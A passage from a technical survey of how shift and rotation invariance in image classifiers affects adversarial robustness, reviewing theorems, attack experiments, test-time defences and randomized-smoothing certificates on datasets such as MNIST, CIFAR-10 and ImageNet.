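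The distance between the orbits allows a much larger margin. A bright dot and a dark dot are √2 apart when they are at different positions and 2 apart when they are at the same one. D is therefore √2, and the limit on the margin is half of that, or 0.71. A simple nonlinear score, the largest pixel value plus the smallest, reaches this limit. The smallest change that brings the score from 1 to 0 lowers the bright pixel and one other pixel by a half each, and has length 0.71.

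| Classifier | Margin with 784 pixels | Dots at other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, using one pixel | 1 | undecided |
| Linear, shift invariant | 0.036 | correct |
| Largest plus smallest pixel | 0.71 | correct |

Invariance itself thus accounts for only the drop from 1 to 0.71. The rest comes from requiring the score to be linear as well.

Singla and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let f(x) be the sum of an image's pixels divided by √d. A linear classifier can separate all shifts of one class from all shifts of the other only if the values of f for the two classes don't overlap. The widest possible gap between the classes is then the gap between their closest values of f. (The paper calls this whole gap the margin, so its figures for the dots are 2 and 2/√d.)

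The proof averages the score of an image x over all its shifts. For any weight vector w of length 1, this average is f(w)·f(x). The lower class's highest score is at least its average, and the higher class's lowest score is at most its average, so the gap between the classes can't exceed f(w) times the difference in f. Since f(w) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the weights are equal and positive, these weights give the widest gap.

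A second theorem covers infinitely wide networks with two layers and no constant terms, trained on an image and its negative. A fully connected network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel, learns a boundary perpendicular to the training image. A convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions learns a boundary that depends only on mean brightness.

The training pair forces these networks to learn a linear boundary, although they could represent curved ones. Because the two images are negatives of each other and have opposite labels, the learned function satisfies f(−z) = −f(z). Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, any function of this kind that such a network can represent is linear. Other training data would not have this effect. Singla and colleagues also trained finite networks on the two dots. The attack had to change the image by about 1 on average for the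 fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

### Shift invariance in trained networks

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks that were exactly invariant to circular shifts. Both had similar accuracy on ordinary images, but the fully connected networks were more accurate under attack, especially when the attacker could make large changes. The fully connected networks kept the same label after a random shift only 16% to 21% of the time.

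A second test on MNIST was the best controlled of the comparisons because it changed only the amount of padding, which wraps pixels from one edge of the image around to the other. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more padding, the filter can slide farther. After a random shift, the predicted label stayed the same for 18% of images with no padding, 38% with 20 pixels and 98% with 28. The more invariant networks were less robust.

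The larger networks showed a similar pattern:

- On SVHN, ResNets (a common type of deep convolutional network) were more accurate than fully connected networks on ordinary images but less accurate under strong attacks.
- On CIFAR-10, the older convolutional network AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network kept 35% and 29% of their labels after a shift, compared with over 75% for ResNets. Their accuracy started lower but fell more slowly as the attack grew.
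- On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two vision transformers kept 84% and 78% of their labels. They were more robust than two ResNets that kept 87% and 88%.

These networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance, so the comparisons are weak evidence about its effect.

In tests on artificial data, invariance sometimes reduced robustness and sometimes increased it. In one dataset, each class consisted of n random vectors with 2,000 coordinates, all perpendicular to one another. The second dataset contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average size of the change that made each network misclassify an example.

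| Data | n | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Invariance made the networks two to three times less robust on random vectors and two to three times more robust on waves. Singla and colleagues point out that the shifts of a single random vector span all 2,000 dimensions, while a shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no dimensions to the class.

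The orbit limit can't explain this reversal. If the examples are random directions of length 1, orbits of different classes are about 1.3 apart for the random vectors and 1.4 for the waves. The limits are therefore about 0.66 and 0.71, well above all the distances in the table. The linear theorem doesn't predict the result for waves either, because every wave has a mean of zero and so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the classes. The convolutional network had to use a nonlinear score, and it was the more robust of the two.

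To separate the effects of dimension and linear margin, Singla and colleagues gave all the examples in a class a shared component, which kept the classes apart as n grew. With 200 examples per class, strengthening this component increased the distance for a fully connected network from 0.060 to 0.170, almost the same as with 50 examples. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the extra dimensions also reduce the linear margin.

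### Robustness to rotations and to small changes

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) tested rotations as well as shifts. They trained ordinary convolutional networks, and networks with built-in equivariance to quarter turns, on images randomly rotated by up to θ degrees. As they raised θ from 0 to 180, they measured how many predictions stayed the same after a random rotation and how many stayed the same under an attack that could change every pixel slightly. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

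Larger rotations in training made both kinds of network more invariant and less robust. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that, for an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, the average distance from a test image to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4, and accuracy under attack fell from about 65% to 20%. But a range of 180 degrees includes the half turn that exchanges 6 and 9, so these drops are partly due to training on a symmetry that the digits don't have.

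Rotation is a much better symmetry for the photographs in CIFAR-10. On this dataset, Kamath and colleagues also combined rotations with two versions of adversarial training, PGD and TRADES. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. The last column of the table shows the fraction of ordinary accuracy that remains under attack.

| Training | Rotations | Ordinary images | Rotated images | Attacked images | Share surviving |
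|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% | 56% |
| PGD | up to 180° | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% | 60% |
| TRADES | none | 79.4% | 32.2% | 46.9% | 59% |
| TRADES | up to 180° | 62.4% | 61.9% | 29.9% | 48% |

Accuracy under attack falls by 12 points with PGD and 17 with TRADES. With PGD, accuracy on ordinary images falls more steeply, and the network keeps a slightly larger share of that accuracy under attack, so it is worse at the whole task rather than especially fragile. With TRADES, the network keeps a smaller share, as one would expect if learning rotations makes a network more fragile.

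The trade-off also held in reverse, as adversarial training against larger changes made predictions less likely to stay the same when an image was rotated. Doing the two kinds of training in sequence didn't work either, because a network trained first to resist attacks and then on rotated images had 0% accuracy under attack.

Part of the loss came from the training schedule. Kamath and colleagues got better results by starting with smaller rotations and weaker attacks and increasing both during training. One PGD network trained this way scored 65.0% on ordinary images, 61.4% on rotated ones and 36.0% under attack, all higher than the scores of a network trained at full strength from the start. Its accuracy under attack was still below the 44.9% of the network trained without rotations. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) similarly found that its best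 jointly trained model did worse than specialised models in nearly every setting. By contrast, Wang and colleagues hold that equivariant layers make networks more robust.

### What the rotation theorem proves

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for a simple artificial task in which the label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 2/√d or −2/√d. A fixed pattern sets the signs of these means, and all the signs flip when the label changes. A "rotation" moves the weak features around a cycle and leaves the strong one in place, just as rotating an image leaves its centre pixel in place.

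The attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d. This is enough to turn a mean of 2/√d into −2/√d, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The theorem says that a classifier with accuracy s on randomly rotated inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

1 − s·(1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.6 and s is 95%, the limit is 37%.

The proof compares an attacked input from one class with an unattacked input from the other. Their weak features have the same distribution, while each value of the strong feature has probability p for one input and 1 − p for the other. Every combination of features therefore occurs at least (1 − p)/p times as often under attack as without it, but with the opposite correct label. If the classifier labels a combination correctly without the attack, it labels the same combination incorrectly under attack. This holds for each rotation, and averaging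 over the rotations gives the theorem.

But the argument limits any accurate classifier, even with no rotation, so it doesn't show that invariance causes the fragility. A classifier that outputs the strong feature is perfectly invariant, because rotations never move that feature, and its accuracy is p on ordinary, rotated and attacked inputs. Putting s = p into the formula gives a limit of p, so the most robust classifier the theorem allows is an invariant one. In this task, the conflict is between robustness and the extra accuracy available from the weak features.

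### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance. Networks can learn it without any built-in symmetry.

They demonstrated it with an invertible network, which turns an image into as many numbers as it has pixel values, without losing information. The first numbers are the logits, one per class, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. On ImageNet, the new images looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate of 29.5% was typical of ordinary networks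 at the time. A gradient-based search gave similar, though approximate, results for a standard ResNet.

The same happened on concentric spheres in 100 dimensions with radii 1 and 10. The network classified points on them with 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but not to use every feature that predicts it. Their alternative loss also trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the network to make that prediction impossible.

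A follow-up by Jacobsen and colleagues gives an exact example on the usual spheres in 500 dimensions. The classifier computes a point's norm from 490 of its coordinates and ignores the other ten. It is almost 100% accurate on random points, but its invariance to any change in those ten coordinates is far too broad a symmetry for the task. Increasing them moves a typical inner point to the outer sphere, a distance of about 0.7, and the prediction stays "inner". The classifier also has the more familiar problem of changing its prediction when the correct label stays the same. This happens when a point on the outer sphere moves about 0.5 along it, so that the ignored coordinates account for more of the point's norm.

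### Robustness in the wrong directions

Training a network to resist small changes can cause excessive invariance too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the fact that pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Suppose the closest image to a given image with a different true label is a distance r away, while some images with the same label are farther away. A classifier that ignores all changes up to slightly more than r gets the closest image wrong. One that ignores only smaller changes may still get the distant images wrong. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images, because it would give a perfect nearest-neighbour classifier.

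Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each digit, they searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments, and then changed the digit to look more like that image. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Method | People agreed on a new label |
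|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | by hand | 88% |

When a change to an image led people to label it differently, the robust models usually kept the original label. On images with a few changed pixels, an ordinary network matched people's new labels 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a model designed to resist such changes. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, the ordinary network matched 33% of the new labels, and a network trained to resist exactly these changes matched none.

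The size of these gaps depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. In the earlier study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network scored only 54% and 0% on the same two kinds of image. Tramèr and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a series of networks they trained in the same way against attacks of increasing size. The larger the changes a network had learned to resist, the less often it agreed with people.

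The problem affects even models with mathematical guarantees. One model was proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatically generated examples with changes of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes of this size never alter the true digit.

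Tramèr and colleagues reduced the harm by adding a correct symmetry, small rotations and shifts, to the adversarial training. The networks then agreed with people more often. Their explanation is that a tidy dataset contains accidental clues, such as the number of bright pixels in an 8, which predict the label and survive large changes. Varying these clues during training forces the network to rely on something else. Even so, networks trained against large changes did worse than an ordinary network.

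### Errors in two opposite caps

A correct symmetry can also bring errors closer to typical points by restricting where the errors can lie. Errors on a sphere are farthest from typical points when they all lie in one small cap, which is impossible if x and −x must get the same label. The following calculation, which is only illustrative, shows how far the error rate must fall to compensate.

In n dimensions, the mean distance from a random point to a single cap containing 1% of the points is about 2.33/√n. Two opposite caps containing 0.5% each begin 2.58/√n above and below the centre. A random point is on average 0.80/√n from the centre in the direction of the nearer cap, so its mean distance to that cap is about 1.78/√n.

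To restore the original mean distance, each cap must begin at (2.33 + 0.80)/√n = 3.13/√n. The two caps together then contain about 0.18% of the points, so the symmetry must reduce the error rate to less than a fifth of its original value to keep the mean distance from falling. If it only halves the error rate, as doubling the data might, the mean distance is only about 2.01/√n.

### Possible explanations for the harm

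Some of these results occur because the assumed symmetry is wrong or too broad. Such a symmetry brings orbits of different classes together, as half turns do with 6 and 9, and leaves no room for a safe boundary. The classifier that ignores ten coordinates shows the same effect exactly. But in the dot example the symmetry is correct by construction, and rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph rarely changes what it shows. None of the experiments compares a correct symmetry with an overly broad one in otherwise identical networks, so they don't show how much of the harm in practice comes from choosing the wrong symmetry.

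The way the classifier combines its responses best explains the loss of robustness, at least in the dot example. Averaging over positions in a linear score reduces the margin to 0.036, while another score with the same invariance keeps it at 0.71. The wave data also show that a shift-invariant network can be more robust than a fully connected one. However, the MNIST padding test included no network with the same invariance and a different final step, so it is unclear whether a better final step would have prevented the loss of robustness.

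Taking a maximum instead of an average can still discard information that distinguishes signals. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the same mean and maximum, although no shift turns one into the other. In *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, Sanborn and Miolane (2023) replace the maximum with a calculation that removes only the effect of the symmetry. They report higher accuracy and better resistance to attacks that exploit excessive invariance.

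Keeping all the information still doesn't guarantee a large margin. Suppose the features of any two inputs differ by at least a times and at most b times their distance up to symmetry. If orbits of different classes are at least D apart, their features are at least aD apart. Picking the class with the nearest features then gives a margin of at least (a/b)·D/2, which equals the orbit limit of D/2 when a = b. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) studies how close a and b can be.

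The guaranteed ratio can be very small. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) builds features by comparing an input with every transformed copy of a template and keeping the best match. For a group of m transformations in d dimensions, its general bounds guarantee a ratio of roughly 1/(m³d), ignoring logarithmic factors. With eight rotations and reflections and 784 pixels, that is about 1 in 400,000, although the ratio may be much larger for particular features.

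The comparison between networks depends on how distance is measured. Straight-line attacks start from images in their usual position, so their results don't reflect that a fully connected network changes most of its labels after a shift. Measuring distance up to symmetry would include these errors, because a shifted copy that gets the wrong label is at distance zero. But it would not improve the result for an exactly invariant network. If such a network misclassifies an input, it also misclassifies every transformed copy, so the nearest error is equally far away by either measure. In the dot example, the shift-invariant linear classifier's margin would still be 0.036.

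## Attack experiments and certified guarantees on real tasks

Researchers have attacked networks with built-in symmetry mainly by rotating or shifting the whole image, which tests the symmetry directly, or by slightly changing individual pixels, which the symmetry doesn't cover.

### Attacks that rotate or shift the image

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared ordinary convolutional networks with three rotation-equivariant designs of the same size. G-CNNs apply each filter in four orientations and in mirror image, so they are equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. H-Nets use filters made of circular waves, so they are equivariant to rotations by any angle. ORNs rotate their filters during the convolution.

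The attacks rotated test images by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 3 pixels, or did both. Another attack moved pixels by small, varying distances to make the network give a chosen wrong label. The table shows the share of altered images that fooled each network, excluding images the network misclassified before they were altered.

| Dataset | Network | Rotations and shifts | Rotations only | Shifts only | Local distortions |
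|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 6.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 3.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST | H-Net | 20.5% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 88.4% | 77.9% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN | 70.1% | 52.1% | 66.5% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 6.8% | 6.5% | 3.4% | – |
| ImageNet | ORN | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.3% | – |

The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks in every test, even though their quarter-turn symmetry doesn't cover a rotation of 10 degrees. The H-Net, whose symmetry does cover small angles, did worst under rotation.

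The CIFAR-10 figures look odd. Shifts of at most 3 pixels fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% on ImageNet. Dumont and colleagues noticed that bird images almost never fooled it, and suggested that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. It may instead have labelled almost every altered image "bird". Such a network would be right about all the birds and wrong about the other nine classes, for an average fooling rate of 90%. In that case, the large gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks could come from a fault in the altered images and would not be good evidence about symmetry.

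Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) ran a stricter test in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They tried 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels on each test image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. A grid with about ten times as many combinations lowered accuracy only slightly, so the smaller search probably found most of the errors.

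They compared built-in equivariance, using a G-CNN, with a form of data augmentation that adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures how much transforming an image changes the predicted probabilities. In the strongest version in the table, each training step tries ten random transformations of an image and uses the one with the largest penalty.

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, worst case |
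|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Equivariant | standard | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Ordinary | random rotations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Equivariant | random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary | random rotations and penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary | worst of ten and penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

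The equivariant network still failed on most images when trained without rotated images, because the attack used angles that its symmetry doesn't include. With rotated training images, the built-in symmetry added 13 points of worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. The penalty added 15 points to the ordinary network, and 19 with the harder transformations. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, which makes these results look slightly better than they should. They did not try the penalty on an equivariant network, and the two methods may work better together.

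They also prove that this kind of robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy, given unlimited data. If every transformed version of an image has the same label probabilities, the best prediction is also the same for every version, so an invariant classifier can be as accurate as any other. With the penalty, ordinary accuracy rose slightly on SVHN, where house numbers often appear at a slant, and fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10. Kamath and colleagues measured robustness to changes in individual pixels, so the trade-off they found doesn't conflict with the theorem.

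A newer experiment on ImageNet also shows that the protection depends closely on the exact symmetry. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) starts from a network that is exactly invariant to circular shifts. During training, it adds positional encodings, extra inputs that mark where each part of the image lies and so break the symmetry. Removing these inputs after training restores exact invariance. Networks that kept the encodings lost much more accuracy than those without them when an attacker searched for the worst circular shift. All the versions performed similarly under practical shifts, which don't belong to the symmetry group.

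### Attacks that change individual pixels

Dumont and colleagues also tried two pixel attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that most increases the loss, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Both attacks fooled almost all the networks completely, and Dumont and colleagues concluded that rotation equivariance added no significant robustness. But they don't give the sizes of the changes, and DeepFool keeps going until it succeeds, so the success rates could be equally high even if some networks took larger changes to fool.

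Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They started with ordinary convolutional networks of 4 or 10 layers and added equivariant layers near the input in several ways:

- A parallel network sends the image through an ordinary layer and a layer equivariant to quarter turns, then passes both sets of features on.
- A second parallel network adds a third branch, which processes the image at several sizes.
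- A weighted network has the same three branches but combines them in a weighted sum.
- A cascaded network applies the ordinary and equivariant layers one after another.

They attacked these networks with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. None of the networks was trained on attacked images. The parallel network with three branches was the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 for two limits on the change to each pixel.

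| Branches at the input | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.5% | below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale | 21.3% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary and rotation | 24.7% | 3.8% |
| All three | 29.6% | 6.0% |

The gains at the smaller limit are large, but these experiments don't show that symmetry caused them. The extra branches also give the next layer more features, and no control network had a second ordinary branch instead. This is a real concern because equivariant layers helped in one arrangement and not in others. The weighted network has the same equivariant branches as the best network, but its accuracy under PGD was close to zero for larger changes, and the cascaded network did equally badly.

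The ranking also changed on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. With an attack limit of 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for the one with a rotation branch. The three-branch network, the most robust on clean images, scored 3.0%.

Wang and colleagues also built networks in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns. They compared the 10-layer version with an adversarially trained ordinary network. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

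| Limit on change per pixel | Ordinary, adversarial training | Fully equivariant, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

The equivariant network scored slightly higher under FGSM at the larger limits, with 60.2% against 57.3% at 0.05. A 4-layer equivariant network was less robust than the 10-layer one, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit of symmetry increases with depth.

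These scores are surprisingly high for a network that never trained on attacked images. A limit of 0.03 is just under 8/255 of the pixel range, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. In *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Lindqvist (2022) found that a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet, a harder task, falls to 0.00% at half that limit.

PGD seems to work at least partly, since it does more damage than FGSM and reduces the equivariant network's accuracy to 12.5% at a limit of 0.10. But Wang and colleagues report no results for an attack designed for equivariant networks or for AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. A stronger attack could change this result, as Feng and colleagues' corrected attacks did for Bayesian networks.

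The comparison network is also only modestly robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) measured an accuracy of 59.4% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The equivariant network's 52.4% would be lower than this even if it held up under the same attack.

### Why the theory doesn't explain the gains

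Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must move before its label changes. The score is the predicted class's lead over another class, divided by the steepest slope of that lead nearby. For example, if the lead is 5 and the slope never exceeds 10, the input must move at least 0.5.

Slopes that are equal along an orbit, as in their theorem, can still be large. The last step of the theorem's proof also wrongly sets the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood equal to the slope at the input, which is usually smaller. In the example of the two concentric spheres, the rotation-invariant score ‖x‖² − 1.3225 has a lead of 0.3225 and a slope of 2 at a point on the inner sphere. Dividing the lead by this slope gives a safe distance of 0.161, but the boundary is only 0.15 away. Dividing by 2.3, the steepest slope on the way to the boundary,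 gives a valid bound of 0.140.

Their other theorem compares how the gradient changes along an orbit and away from it. It uses the symbol for "much greater than" without giving a factor, so one can't derive a distance from it. It also can't apply to quarter turns, because their orbits are separate points with no direction along them.

Most of the tested networks don't meet the theorems' assumptions either. The parallel networks are equivariant only in their first few layers, not as a whole. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem about slopes doesn't cover changes of scale, because these don't preserve lengths, yet their best parallel network has a scale branch. The robustness they measured may be real, but the theorems don't explain it.

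Looking at which features a network uses may be more informative. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) studies a rotation-equivariant quantum classifier. It tests the classifier on images that PGD had altered to fool other models, and traces part of the weakness to the average brightness of rings around the image's centre. Rotation leaves these averages unchanged, so an invariant model can rely on them, but an attacker can change one by slightly altering every pixel in the ring. Shift-invariant linear classifiers have the same problem with the average brightness of the whole image.

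Removing the ring averages from the model made it more robust to attacks from every other model tested and preserved more ordinary accuracy than adversarial training. Because the attacks came from other models, the results don't show how well the change would work against an attack on the classifier itself.

### Defences that transform the image at test time

Lindqvist's defence relies on ordinary networks not being invariant. An adversarial change exploits a network's response to one particular image, and flipping the image often makes the attack fail. The defence therefore flips every image horizontally before classifying it. A second version inverts the brightness of every pixel and uses a network trained on inverted images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

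| Attack | No defence | Flip | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 0.0% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| PGD, limit 16/255 | 0.0% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Square Attack, limit 0.05 | 4.9% (flip test), 4.0% (inversion test) | 47.5% | 48.1% |

The Square Attack, which changes random squares and uses no gradients, still did considerable damage.

An attacker who knows about the flip can easily defeat this defence by flipping the image, attacking the network as usual and flipping the result back. The defence then undoes the last flip and gives the network the image that fools it. The change to the image is no larger than in an ordinary attack. The defence can work only if the network is not fully invariant to flips, because otherwise flipping the image would not affect its output.

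Against attackers who know the defence, Lindqvist uses four copies of the image: the original, a flipped copy, an inverted copy, and one that is both flipped and inverted. The defence outputs a label that at least two of the copies receive. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) explains that the four transformations form a group, so an attacker who first flips or inverts the image only changes the order of the copies.

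Lindqvist also reports near-normal accuracy against informed attackers. The explanation given is that the network's outputs for the copies conflict, which misdirects the attack's search. This is a weak reason to expect security, because an attacker can add up the losses for all four copies and follow the slope of the total, as in an attack on a group of four networks. Conflicting outputs may make the search harder, but they don't rule out a change that fools two copies in the same way.

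Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, instead try to repair the image. Their defence flips, resizes or rotates the image, computes the network's features for each version, and undoes the transformation in the features. For a clean image, the results nearly match the original features. An attack usually makes them differ, so the defence searches for a small change to the image that makes them match again, and classifies the repaired image.

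They tested two attacks that account for the defence. One tries to fool the classifier while keeping the features in agreement. The other, BPDA, runs the repair but computes gradients as if the image were left unchanged, which avoids the repair's unstable gradients. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for an adversarially trained network at an attack limit of 4/255.

| Attack | No defence | Random control | Restoring equivariance |
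|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| PGD, ignores the defence | 26.5% | 28.0% | 32.2% |
| Keeps features in agreement | 26.5% | 28.0% | 32.2% |
| BPDA | 26.5% | 28.0% | 30.4% |

The defence raises accuracy by 5.7 points against an attacker who ignores it and by 3.9 points under BPDA, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. The random control gains 1.5 points, so equivariance accounts for only 2.4 of the 3.9 points under BPDA. The test used a random 2% of the dataset. If that means 1,000 of the 50,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

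Mao and colleagues also prove that restoring agreement among more features raises an upper bound on accuracy. A higher bound allows better accuracy but doesn't guarantee that the defence achieves it.

A similar defence from 2021, also by Mao and colleagues, was less robust than they reported. They reported at least 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they computed their attacks on the underlying network and then applied them to the defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* attacked the complete system with BPDA, averaging over 16 random runs at each step. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, a percentage point below the same network with no defence. With the randomness removed, it fell to 56.4%.

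### How random noise gives a guarantee

An attack can prove that an error exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak.

A network's true accuracy under the worst attack therefore lies between its certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and certified prediction) and its accuracy under the strongest known attack. Proving that an invariant network is more robust than an ordinary one would require showing that the invariant network's certified accuracy exceeds the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

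Randomized smoothing produces certificates for almost any classifier. It adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. Suppose this label wins with probability p. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, give the standard result that no change smaller than

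r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output.

In the proof, the most fragile classifier that still gives the label with probability p has a flat boundary, perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the input. For p = 0.8, the boundary must be 0.84σ from the input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so that 80% of the noisy copies land on the correct side. The label keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the input to the boundary, a distance of 0.42 when σ = 0.5.

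The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. One has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even perfect agreement only shows that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

### Extending the guarantee along orbits

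Schuchardt and Günnemann use invariance to enlarge the certified region. If an invariant classifier gives the same label to every input within r of x, it must also give that label to every transformed copy of those inputs. The guarantee therefore covers every input whose distance up to symmetry from x is less than r.

This requires the smoothed classifier, not just the original one, to be invariant. They prove that it is invariant to rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings of points. Normal noise has the same distribution in every direction, so rotating an input before adding the noise gives the same distribution as rotating it afterward.

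The method is applied to point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface, such as a laser scanner produces. Shifts are the simplest case, because subtracting the average movement of the points removes the shift. Suppose a cloud has two points on a line, at 0 and 1, and the guarantee has a radius of 0.42. An attacker moves the points to 5 and 6.2. The total change is about 7.2, far outside the ordinary guarantee. After subtracting the average movement of 5.1, the remaining changes are −0.1 and 0.1. Their total size is about 0.14, which is within the radius, so the invariant classifier must keep its label.

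Schuchardt and Günnemann examined whether invariance also gives a larger radius against changes that don't involve the symmetry, by looking for the most fragile classifier among invariant ones only. For shifts, the certified region is exactly the same as before, so no better certificate is possible from the same information, but for rotations it is strictly larger. In an extreme case, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of total size 0.01, the guarantee against scaling the cloud grows from about 0.4 to 0.73.

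The stronger rotation certificate loses its advantage when the cloud is large compared with the noise, as it is in practice. The MNIST point clouds have an average size of 10.67, and useful accuracy requires much smaller noise. In tests with σ = 0.1, the stronger certificate covered no altered clouds that the weaker one missed.

The simpler method made a large difference when the attack included a rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann changed the clouds randomly by 0.1 in total and then rotated them by up to 10 degrees. With the ordinary certificate, certified accuracy fell almost to zero at 2 degrees. For MNIST, this is because rotating a cloud of size 10.67 by 2 degrees moves it by 2 × 10.67 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.37, which is more than the largest possible certified radius of 3.2 × 0.1 = 0.32. With the certificates that use invariance, certified accuracy stayed almost constant at all angles.

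Both cases used the same invariant networks, so the experiment shows that knowing about the symmetry makes it possible to prove more about a network. It does not show that building in the symmetry makes a network more resistant to other changes.

The symmetry must also be correct for the task. Otherwise the proof is still valid but can guarantee a wrong answer, such as the label "6" for a 6 rotated 180 degrees into a 9.

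### A definition of robustness that includes symmetry

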